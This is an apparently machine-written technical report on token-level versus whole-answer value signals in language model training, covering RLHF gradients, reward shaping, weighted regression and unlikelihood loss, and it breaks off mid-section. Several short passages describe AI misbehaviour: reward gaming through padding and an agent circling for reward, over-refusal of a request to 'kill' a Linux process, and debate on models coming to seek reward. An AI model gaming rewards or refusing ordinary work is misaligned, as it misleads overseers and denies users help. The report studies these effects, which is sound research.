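# Token-level versus sequence-level value signals in language model training

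## What is a value signal, and what can it be attached to?

A language model is a program that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Companies that build these models want them to be helpful, honest and civil as well as fluent, and they train these traits with value signals. A value signal is any label, score, weight or mask that marks a piece of text as more or less desirable for the model to produce. Most value signals are sequence-level, meaning that one judgement covers a whole answer or document. A token-level signal gives each token its own judgement or weight. It is an open question whether token-level signals give a model steadier values or mainly teach it which words to avoid.

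### How a language model learns

The small unit is the token, usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Training makes real text more probable. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as a sum with one term per token:

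L(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to lower the sum of these terms. The formula treats kind and cruel text alike, so correctly predicting an insult in the training data lowers the loss like any other correct prediction. Token-level signals depend on each token having its own term, which lets a developer scale or delete one term without changing the others.

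In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly web text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a string of unrelated facts. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token loss to example conversations with good answers. Developers usually mask the user's question, so the model receives it as input but is not trained to predict it.

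Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise a score rather than to copy examples. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its output, the reward, is a single number for a whole answer. The language model then writes answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and a further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers now often use the result of that check as the reward.

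In this setting researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. They also keep a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, to measure how far training has moved the policy. The measure is the KL divergence. For one position in the text, with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σᵥ π(v) log [π(v) / π_ref(v)]

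If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two words and the policy has shifted to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. RLHF typically maximises the reward minus a constant times this divergence. This penalty is used because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high rewards for nonsense.

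### One answer, judged at three sizes

Suppose a user asks why their home Wi-Fi has stopped working, and the model replies, "Restart the router and wait a minute. Only an idiot would need to ask." The first sentence gives sound advice, but the second insults the user.

A document label gives the whole answer one mark. A judge who cares most about the repair may pass the answer, a judge who cares about manners may fail it, and an averaging scheme gives a mark in between. None of these marks shows where the problem is. Sentence labels locate it by marking the advice good and the insult bad. Token labels can be more specific, marking "idiot" bad, "restart" and "router" good, and "the" neutral.

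Labelling smaller units does not always help. "Only you would need to ask" is rude because of how its words combine, though none of them is rude alone, so a token label is only as good as the judge's reading of the context. The same problem arises in code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored Python files line by line against a style guide and noted that whether a line breaks the guide can depend on the lines before it.

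### The judgement, the loss and the channel

The phrase "token-level method" can leave unclear what happens at the level of tokens. A developer has to choose separately which unit to judge, which unit's loss the judgement will change, and whether to apply the judgement as a label in the text, a weight on the loss, a mask or a reward. Papers that report a gain from finer signals sometimes change more than one of these choices.

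Korbak and colleagues illustrate the separation clearly because they kept the judged unit fixed and varied how its score was used. All their methods start from an automatic score for each segment, which is a sentence or a line of code. Filtering averages those scores over a document and discards documents below a threshold, so it would either keep the whole Wi-Fi answer, including the insult, or discard all of it, including the advice. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's term in the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β sets how strongly scores matter. With β at 1, a segment scoring 0 keeps its full weight and a segment scoring −1 drops to 0.37. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts an estimate of the expected score at every token, so tokens within one sentence can receive different weights even though they share one score. Unlikelihood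 training lowers the probability of every token in a low-scoring segment, "an" as well as "idiot". Conditional training weights all segments equally and puts a control token, a special token that marks the segment's quality, before each one.

Masks also come in more than one form. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model. Medical knowledge is a capability rather than a value, but the mechanism is the same. They classified individual tokens as medical or not. Under loss masking, they deleted the medical tokens' terms from the loss, but the model could still read those tokens as context for later ones. Under removal, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The two versions have the same judged unit and the same loss unit, and differ only in what the model can see.

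| Method | Unit judged | Unit whose loss changes | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Segment, then averaged | Document | Mask (removal from the data) |
| Reward-weighted regression | Segment | Segment | Weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Segment | Token | Weight |
| Conditional training | Segment | None; ordinary loss throughout | Label in the text |
| Token-level loss masking | Token | Token | Mask |
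| RLHF with one score per answer | Whole answer | Every token, with equal credit | Reward |

Supervised fine-tuning combines token-level targets with a sequence-level judgement. Lambert describes it as a per-token update and contrasts it with RLHF, which works on whole responses. That is right about the targets, since fine-tuning supplies a correct token at every position. But somebody chose the example answer as a whole, and the loss treats each of its tokens as equally worth copying.

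### Why one score moves every token

An algorithm can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of its tokens. The policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning for language models, multiplies the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens by the answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Every token therefore gets the same credit. In Lambert's example, two answers score 3 and 1. The average is 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the algorithm gives every token the advantage of its answer.

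Suppose the lower-scoring answer is the rude one above and the other answer is only its first sentence. Training then pushes down every word of the rude answer, including "router". Penalizing the advice does no harm here, because the advice also appears in the other answer and the two pushes on it cancel, leaving a net penalty on the insult. Real batches seldom contain such a well-matched pair, and real answers are much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for credit assignment (deciding which parts of an output get the praise or blame for its score), puts a typical answer at about 500 tokens for simple school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage "a crude approximation", though one that works for shorter outputs.

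Tokens that receive equal credit can still be pushed by different amounts. The push on the sampled token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.99 gets a far smaller push than a token at 0.1. Some algorithms also assign unequal credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for instance, trains an extra network to predict the expected reward at each token, which lets it turn one reward into credit that varies along the answer.

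### What counts as a robust value

In this report, a robust value is a disposition that holds in unfamiliar situations, survives further training and does not depend on fixed wording. Researchers can test each property.

A value signal needs to be distinguished from a surface pattern. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that responded with a stock apology about harm when asked how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. A model that reacts to the word in this way has learned to associate a string with a phrase. It would presumably help a user who wrote "stop" instead, and it could still comply with a dangerous request in mild language. The stock phrase also occupies only the opening of the answer, and training that changes little beyond the first few tokens is called shallow alignment. Lambert cautions against blaming only the training method for these refusals,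 since the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also contributed.

An experimenter can test unfamiliar situations by tying a value to a surface feature and then separating them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed models a series of choices by an imaginary user who, for example, always preferred a harmless, formally worded option to a just, informally worded one. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose a harmless, informal option or a just, formal one. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value in only 30% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. The examples were in the prompt and changed no parameters, so the result concerns how models infer another person's preferences and provides little evidence about values instilled by training. However, the same design can be used to study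 training.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a fictional charter. They then fine-tuned the models on decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later called for different choices, the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the model followed the charter in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a control model that had never read about it. For Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The value carried over to some new cases, but unevenly.

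Further training is a harsher test of a learned value. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with decisions that favoured profit, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Later training can also weaken a value without conflicting with it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a hundred harmless examples removed most of its refusals.

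Rewording the prompt is the easiest test to run and the easiest to pass. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in their choices across 262 paraphrased prompts, though it does not extend that finding to arbitrary rewording. A model that always gives the same answer would also pass, so a good test also changes the values at stake and checks that the answer changes with them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) did both, and the models' clinical decisions held under paraphrase and changed with the values. The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that models reported for themselves shifted moderately with the prompt, while their decisions in concrete scenarios stayed stable.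 Together with the ship dispatchers, this is a good reason to score models' choices and distrust the values they report.

### Early and late signals

A model can receive the same signal during pretraining, fine-tuning, or the stage between them, which researchers call midtraining. The effect of timing is easy to mistake for an effect of granularity. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training from the start with ordinary pretraining followed by conditional training, and found that the early version produced less toxic text. However, their comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the early models saw labels on 3.3 billion tokens and the late ones on 1.6 billion or 330 million.

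A value taught early in training may not last. Baines and colleagues used 190 million tokens of charter documents, and a small amount of later fine-tuning overrode them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the effects of the pretraining data persisted through later training, and further harmless fine-tuning did not cause the reversion that earlier work had predicted. The first study fine-tuned on examples that contradicted the value, while the second used multiple-choice questions and Python code. An experiment that compares token masks in pretraining with answer scores in fine-tuning changes the timing, the unit and the channel at once, so a difference in its results cannot be attributed to finer-grained credit.

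## When do token scores and a single answer score teach the same thing?

Suppose two models differ only in how their answers are scored during training. One receives a single score for each finished answer. The other receives a score at every token, and those scores add up to the answer's score. Under the basic form of reinforcement learning, the two models get the same training on average. The proof of this depends on certain conditions, and token scores can make a difference when those conditions don't hold.

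### One score at the end

In this setting the state sₜ is the prompt x together with the tokens written before position t, and the action is the next token yₜ. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the finished answer y receives a reward R(x, y) and every earlier step receives zero. The developer wants to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y)

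Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The parameters affect the probabilities π but not the reward. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so the gradient of J, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest, is

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where E is the average over answers that the model writes. Since log π(y | x) is a sum over the answer's tokens, this splits into one term per token:

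∇J = E[R(x, y) (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)], with gₜ = ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Each gₜ is the change in the parameters that makes token t more likely after its prefix, the text that comes before it.

### A score at every token

Now suppose a judge gives each token a reward rₜ, which can depend only on the token and the text before it, and r₁ + … + r_T = R. A token cannot influence earlier rewards, so it seems fairer to credit it only with the rewards from its own position onwards.

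Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged. At any prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, and therefore

E[gₜ | sₜ] = Σᵥ π(v | sₜ) ∇ log π(v | sₜ) = Σᵥ ∇π(v | sₜ) = ∇1 = 0

In words, the pushes towards the possible next tokens cancel when each counts as often as the model picks that token. They still cancel after multiplication by any number that the prefix determines. The prefix determines the rewards already earned, so those rewards contribute nothing on average:

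E[R gₜ] = E[(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) gₜ]

The left side uses one score for the whole answer, and the right side uses token scores. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, proved a general version of this result. It holds even when nobody knows the token rewards, as long as the answer's score equals their sum. It also doesn't assume that the earlier steps earn zero reward. The researchers find that assumption implausible because a reader can usually grasp the main idea of an answer from the first 80% of its words.

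### What the average leaves out

The two schemes can still differ greatly in noise. In the Wi-Fi example, suppose the model first proposes a fix, which works half the time and earns 10 points if it does. The model then ends with either a friendly line worth 1 point or an insult worth 0, each with probability 0.5. For simplicity, we treat this closing line as one token. Training raises the friendly line's raw score by half the credit when the model picks it, and lowers that score by half the credit when the model picks the insult.

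If an answer contains a working fix followed by an insult, and the whole answer scores 10, training on this sample makes the insult considerably more likely. Such errors cancel over many samples, but the number of samples needed depends on whether credit is assigned per token or per answer.

| Credit given to the closing line | Average push towards friendliness | Variance of the push |
|---|---|---|
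| Whole score | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| Whole score minus 5.5, the average score | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Points for the closing line only | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Whole score minus the score expected after the fix | 0.25 | 0 |

Subtracting an expected score is legitimate for the same reason as before: the prefix determines it, so it cancels on average. The last row is an estimate of the advantage, which for a single token is

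A(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)

V is the final score expected from the prefix, and Q is the final score expected after the model adds the token. In this example, the advantage removes all the noise without anyone scoring the closing line separately. An accurate forecast of the final score can therefore replace token labels.

Algorithms differ in how they make this forecast. PPO's extra network, the critic, predicts V at every prefix. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score, as in the second row. He and colleagues conjecture that PPO has the theoretical advantage because its forecast changes over the course of the answer, if its critic is well trained. But Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, left critics out because they had found no general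 and scalable way to make them reliable.

### What breaks the equality

The proof works only if the prefix determines the rewards already earned. A judge who reads the finished answer and then divides its score among the tokens violates this condition, because an early token's share depends on later text. Dropping the earlier shares can then change the average gradient, even if all the shares add up to R.

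Discounting is another source of difference. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and one reward at the end of a 500-token answer, the first token receives less than 1% of the credit that the last token does. A reward given at the first token would reach that token in full, so the judge's placement of points now matters. If a developer discounts the answer's score but uses the standard gradient formula for undiscounted rewards, He and colleagues point out, the result puts more weight on later tokens, although the discount was meant to favour earlier ones. In practice, developers usually set γ at or near 1.

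Normalisation can also cause problems. GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, which the prefix does not determine. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets −0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much. Centring token rewards can penalise length. Subtracting 0.01 from every token's reward lowers the total reward by 1 for the shorter answer and by 10 for the longer one. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation leaves He and colleagues less concerned, and they liken it to a change in the learning rate.

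The equality also assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. To save computing time, developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the answers come from an older version of the policy. An exact correction would multiply each answer's reward by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio is a product of token ratios, and for long answers it varies too much to be usable. PPO and GRPO use each token's own ratio instead. Zheng and colleagues showed that this is a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the token ratios with 1 plus the sum of their changes. If ten tokens each become 1% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.10. With 500 such tokens, the product is about 145 and the approximation gives 6. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) traces the error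 to the prefixes, which still come from the old policy even though the ratios correct the choice of token at each prefix.

PPO uses clipping to keep the policy being trained close to the one that wrote the answers. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a limit such as 1.2, positive credit no longer raises that probability, and below 0.8 negative credit no longer lowers it. The result can therefore depend on whether the developer adds the token and answer scores before clipping. Suppose an answer has an advantage of +1, a token-level judge adds −0.5 for one of its tokens, and that token's ratio has reached 1.3. If the developer adds the two numbers first, the credit is +0.5 and clipping cancels it. If the developer keeps them as separate terms, clipping cancels only the +1, and the remaining −0.5 makes the token less likely. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a study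 of credit assignment for AI agents that use software tools, proves that the two versions have the same gradient while the policy is still the one that wrote the answers, and notes that clipping can make them differ afterwards. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO clips each token separately, whereas group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips whole answers, although both give every token in an answer the same advantage.

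These departures can have large practical effects. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on 90 competition problems. When every update used fresh answers, the best method was the plain policy gradient with a correction for small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Dividing by length kept training stable but lowered accuracy, and removing the correction made training collapse. When they made two or four updates per batch, training without clipping collapsed early, so clipping helps keep the approximation usable even though it breaks the exact equality. The experiments measured mathematical accuracy and did not test whether the same choices affect a model's values.

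### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Token rewards with a different total define a different goal, unless the difference is the same for every answer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. The learner then receives an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

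F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other kind of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. The first result is easiest to see without discounting. Each intermediate potential is then added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

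For text, this requires that the potential depend only on the prefix, that γ match the discount used in training, and that every finished answer have the same potential, normally zero. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formal version of the last condition, which sets aside one state when there is no discounting, in this case the end of the answer.

Suppose a scoring model predicts a final score of 0.5 from the prompt alone. Its prediction rises to 0.7 after the first token and falls to 0.2 after the second, and the finished three-token answer scores 0.9. If each token's reward is the change in score after it is added, the rewards are as follows.

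| Token | Score before and after | Token reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.7 → 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The token rewards sum to 0.4, which is the final 0.9 minus the initial 0.5. The same 0.5 is subtracted for every answer to this prompt, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. This is potential-based shaping, with the forecasts as potentials and a potential of zero at the end. The last token's reward of 0.7 is the true reward of 0.9 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.2.

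The second token lowered the forecast by 0.5, yet its credit in the last column is +0.2 because the answer recovered. To discourage that token directly, a developer has to count only its own reward of −0.5 and ignore later rewards. This is sound if the forecasts are accurate, since −0.5 is then the token's true advantage. If 0.2 was a bad forecast, training penalizes a harmless token. PPO usually balances these two approaches with a setting called λ. When λ is 0, PPO relies on the critic's next forecast, which gives little noise but passes on the critic's errors, and when λ is 1, it relies on the rewards that actually followed. He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as the typical range. Several methods for dividing an answer's score also use differences between prefix scores, so they involve the same choice.

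A bonus for good words can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 for each polite word. An honest answer scores 1 and has no polite words, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 before the bonus and has three. The bonus raises the flattering answer to 1.1, above the honest one. With six polite words it would score 1.4, so the bonus also rewards padding. The developer could prevent this by treating 0.1 times the number of polite words so far as a potential. The flattering answer would then lose the 0.3 bonus at its end and return to 0.8.

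Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reinforcement learning to extra rewards that did not cancel out in this way. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away. A language model cannot return to an earlier prefix, but it can similarly keep collecting reward by adding polite words if each one earns a reward with no later deduction.

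Safe shaping gives a learner a head start without changing which answers it learns to prefer. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for learners that store an estimated value for each action, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. Language models trained by policy gradient do not store such estimates, so the result is only an analogy for them. If the score for the whole answer does not penalize dishonesty, safe shaping will not move an honest answer above a dishonest one. Token scores can correct the ranking only by changing the total score, and that change can also make the ranking worse.

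He and colleagues ask why some published methods beat PPO when they add token rewards: is it the finer credit, or extra information that the token rewards bring in? These methods include ones that take the token rewards from a model trained on whole-answer preferences. A fair test would add the same information to the answer's single score and see whether the gain remains.

### Which computations does credit strengthen?

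The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends it to the full set of reward changes that preserve those policies, so one optimum is compatible with many rewards. The reverse problem, that many policies can fit one reward, matters more for values. If every truthful answer in training is also formally worded, a model that has learned truthfulness and one that has learned formality earn the same scores, so reaching the optimum on the training prompts does not determine which of the two a model has learned.

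*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that researchers should look at what reward does to the network. In the policy gradient algorithms Turner discusses, such as PPO, rewarding an action strengthens the computations that produced it, so reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. The network is processing trash and bins at those moments, so Turner expects the update to strengthen that processing without automatically creating a desire for the button. Rewarding success also favours whatever always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in training, the agent may learn to seek red objects.

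In the gradient formula, the term gₜ changes the parameters that the network used to choose token t, and the credit sets the size and direction of that change. Credit on the wrong token therefore strengthens the wrong computation. But when token scores and a whole-answer score have equal expected gradients, they strengthen the same computations on average. Finer credit can still change what the model learns by reducing noise in a finite run or by breaking one of the conditions above.

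One objection to Turner's essay was that a policy that acts to get reward will outscore one that tries to finish the task wherever the two goals require different actions, so training favors it. The writer Gwern made a different argument in reply to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024). In Gwern's example, a simple network learns to pull the left of two levers because that lever gives reward. When the rewards swap, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. A second network has a memory and receives the history of its rewards. After the same kind of training, when the rewards swap, it tries the old lever a few times, gets no reward and switches, with no change to its parameters. The policy gradient has then trained a network that does pursue reward.

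Turner has since conceded that reinforcement learning may strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that language models already picked up from pretraining text about reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a model that primarily seeks its reward signal. Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, withdrew the review, later restored it, and settled on a middle position. He agrees that being trained with reward does not by definition make a model care about it, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

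Nobody in this exchange compared token credit with answer credit, so it offers a way to think about granularity but no measurements. Gwern's example is still a useful reminder that credit is one of several influences on what a model learns, since both networks had the same learning algorithm and reward but differed in what they could remember and observe.

### What finer credit can separate

The case for token-level credit rests on features that appear in an answer without affecting its quality. When an answer opens with "Great question!" and then explains a tax rule correctly, a high whole-answer score strengthens both the greeting and the explanation. If the greeting has no effect on quality, low scores on poor answers that contain it will eventually cancel this push, as happened with the Wi-Fi advice. But training may end before then, leaving the model with a habit it picked up by chance.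 Accurate token credit would give the greeting an advantage of zero from the start.

However, even perfect credit assignment does not remove every irrelevant habit. If the model writes better explanations after a cheerful greeting, the greeting raises the expected score and so has a positive advantage. The advantage measures how well the model does after a token, regardless of how a judge rates the token itself. To keep training from strengthening the greeting, a developer would need both a judge who marks it as worthless and a form of credit that ignores what follows it.

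Dividing an answer's score among its tokens can also create false precision. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge answers by meaningful units, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, while a single token often means little outside its context. When the only evidence is a noisy score for the whole answer, dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify errors in the reward model. The paper recommends dividing the score among sentences first and making only limited adjustments within each sentence. In its experiments, this made training more stable and kept the results competitive with other ways of assigning credit. This supports limiting how finely to divide a whole-answer score, but it is weaker evidence against token labels from a judge who has seen a specific error.

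Some values depend on the whole answer rather than on any one token. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a used car's inspection report, and the model writes, "The engine runs well, the tyres are new and the interior is clean." The report also says that the brakes failed. Every word of the summary is true, so a judge who labels words has no token to penalise, but leaving out the brakes could get someone killed. A judge who scores the whole answer can give it a low score for that omission. He et al. argue more generally that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are hard to break down by token, whereas the KL penalty has a natural value at each token.

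A forecast of the final score can locate part of the problem. Just before the summary ends, the model could still mention the brakes, so the expected score might be 0.6. When the model stops, the expected score falls to 0.1, and the marker that ends the answer receives −0.5. This penalty makes stopping there less likely but doesn't identify what to add. The model learns to mention the brakes only if it sometimes does so during training and gets a better score. The forecast also requires a judge who has read the inspection report, because the summary alone doesn't show that anything is missing.

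## How does weighting text by its value change what a model learns?

In reinforcement learning, the scored text comes from the model itself. A developer can instead score text that already exists, such as web pages or example answers, and make some of it count for more in the next-token loss. The model then learns to maximise

Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the weight of token t. With every weight at 1, this is ordinary training. The weights can come from a judge or from the model itself, and the choice affects both what the model learns and which words it learns it from.

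### Weights from a score

Reward-weighted regression sets wₜ to exp(R/β), where R is the score of the segment that contains the token. Suppose a model could fit the weighted data perfectly, and let d(y) be the share of segment y among all the segments that follow a given prefix. Training then maximises the sum of d(y) w(y) log p(y) over those segments. Dividing the products d(y) w(y) by their total turns them into a probability distribution, and the best fit is to copy that distribution:

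p(y) = d(y) w(y) / Σ d(y′) w(y′)

Halving a segment's weight has the same effect as halving how often it occurs. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved the same rule for individual tokens with fixed weights.

Suppose 10% of the segments in a body of text are bad, and good segments score 0 while bad ones score −1. With β at 0.5, good text has a weight of 1 and bad text a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135. The bad share falls to 0.0135 / (0.9 + 0.0135), about 1.5%. It would be 3.9% with β at 1, and 0.07% with β at 0.2. A very small β nearly deletes the bad text, so the model also learns very little from the facts and grammar in it.

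Exponential weights are always positive, so the model still imitates bad text, only less often. The 1.5% figure also depends on the context. In this example, the weights divide the odds of bad text by 7.4 after every prefix. In a hostile forum thread where 90% of replies are insults, a model that fit the weighted data perfectly would still produce insults 55% of the time. Where every continuation is an insult, the weights cancel and the model learns the same distribution as it would without weighting. A user could create such a context by pasting a hostile thread into the prompt.

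### Subtracting the expected score

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the score R in the exponent with the advantage R − V, where V is the expected score, so the weight becomes exp((R − V)/β). The paper derives this formula by maximizing expected improvement over the policy that produced the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from that policy. In the derivation, β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it.

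Korbak and colleagues adapted the method to pretraining text by giving the language model a small extra output that estimates V at every token, so the weights change from token to token within a segment. The table uses β = 0.5 and invented estimates for two sentences, the rude "Only an idiot would need to ask" and the polite "Only an administrator can change this setting".

| Text so far | Expected score V | Next token's weight in the polite sentence | Next token's weight in the rude sentence |
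|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence | −0.1 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| "Only an" | −0.6 | 3.32 | 0.45 |
| "Only an idiot" | −1.0 | – | 1.00 |

"Administrator" gets a large weight because the sentence's final score is higher than the estimate based on its opening. After "idiot", the estimate already equals the final score, so the model learns "would need to ask" at full weight. Reward-weighted regression would instead give every word of the rude sentence a weight of 0.135.

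A perfect fit gives the same probabilities despite these differences. If V depends only on the text before a token, it scales the weights of all possible next tokens equally. In the first two rows, for example, the rude weight is still 0.135 times the polite one. The differences do change how much of the training goes to each prefix, which matters because a real network cannot fit every prefix perfectly.

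Peng and colleagues found that subtracting a value estimate, V, from the return before weighting matters a great deal for controlling simulated bodies. On a four-legged walker, reward-weighted regression scored 181 and advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts V, scored 5,067. On a one-legged hopper they scored 605 and 3,405, though they tied at making a simulated dog trot. Advantage-weighted regression also reused data from earlier policies, so the gap does not isolate the effect of V, but removing V alone noticeably hurt performance. Peng and colleagues also had to cap the weights, because the exponential occasionally produces one large enough to disrupt training. The improvement did not carry over cleanly to language. When Korbak and colleagues compared these objectives in pretraining, conditional training gave the best overall trade-off.

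A developer can also learn the weights from preferences between whole texts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained a network to give each token a score between 0 and 1, so that the combined scores ranked texts in the preferred order. For fine-tuning on example texts, they divided each token's score by the sum of the scores in its text. The resulting weights shift emphasis between tokens within a text but don't favour better texts. For example, a text whose tokens all score 0.9 gets the same weights as an equally long text whose tokens all score 0.1.

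### Pushing bad text down

Positive weights can only weaken imitation of bad text, so training against it requires a different term in the objective. Unlikelihood training maximises log(1 − p) for an unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. Korbak and colleagues applied this to the low-scoring segments and kept the ordinary log p for the others.

The effect on each word follows from how the model turns raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. When a token's logit z rises slightly, its probability rises at the rate p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

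d log(1 − p) / dz = −[1 / (1 − p)] · p(1 − p) = −p

The downward push on a token is therefore proportional to the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 after "Only an" and "to" a probability of 0.95 after "would need". The push on "to" is nearly fifty times the push on "idiot". Training hardly changes the probability of the word that carries the insult, and pushes much harder on a harmless word because it was predictable.

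Good text counteracts this, because "to" follows "need" there as well. If 90% of the text is good, the two terms have equal strength, and the model cannot distinguish good contexts from bad ones, then the probability of "to" settles at 0.9 when it should be close to 1. A capable model can distinguish the contexts by the earlier "idiot", so most of the damage stays in passages that already contain the insult, where the model learns less natural continuations.

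This behaviour suits the loss's original purpose, which was to reduce repetition (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*). When their language model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short phrases in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalised tokens that had already appeared in the context, except the correct next token, and trained the model towards the correct token at the same time. A repeated word does harm when the model gives it too much probability, so a push proportional to p is strongest where it is needed. An insult can do harm even at a probability of 0.02, where the push is weak. Korbak and colleagues' version also has no correct token to train towards, so the lost probability goes to the other candidates in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalising "idiot" directly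 raises the logit of "fool" as well as that of "administrator", although the network may also extend the penalty to similar words.

Minimising log p for bad tokens seems simpler, and it would target the right word, with a push of −(1 − p), or −0.98 for "idiot" and −0.05 for "to". But log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training could keep pushing down a word that the model had already stopped using. The unlikelihood push fades as p approaches zero.

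### The reward hidden in ordinary fine-tuning

A different line of work takes the weights from the model's own confidence. It began with a reading of supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the fine-tuning gradient for an example answer y* as an average over answers that the model might write itself:

∇ log π(y* | x) = E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) ∇ log π(y | x)]

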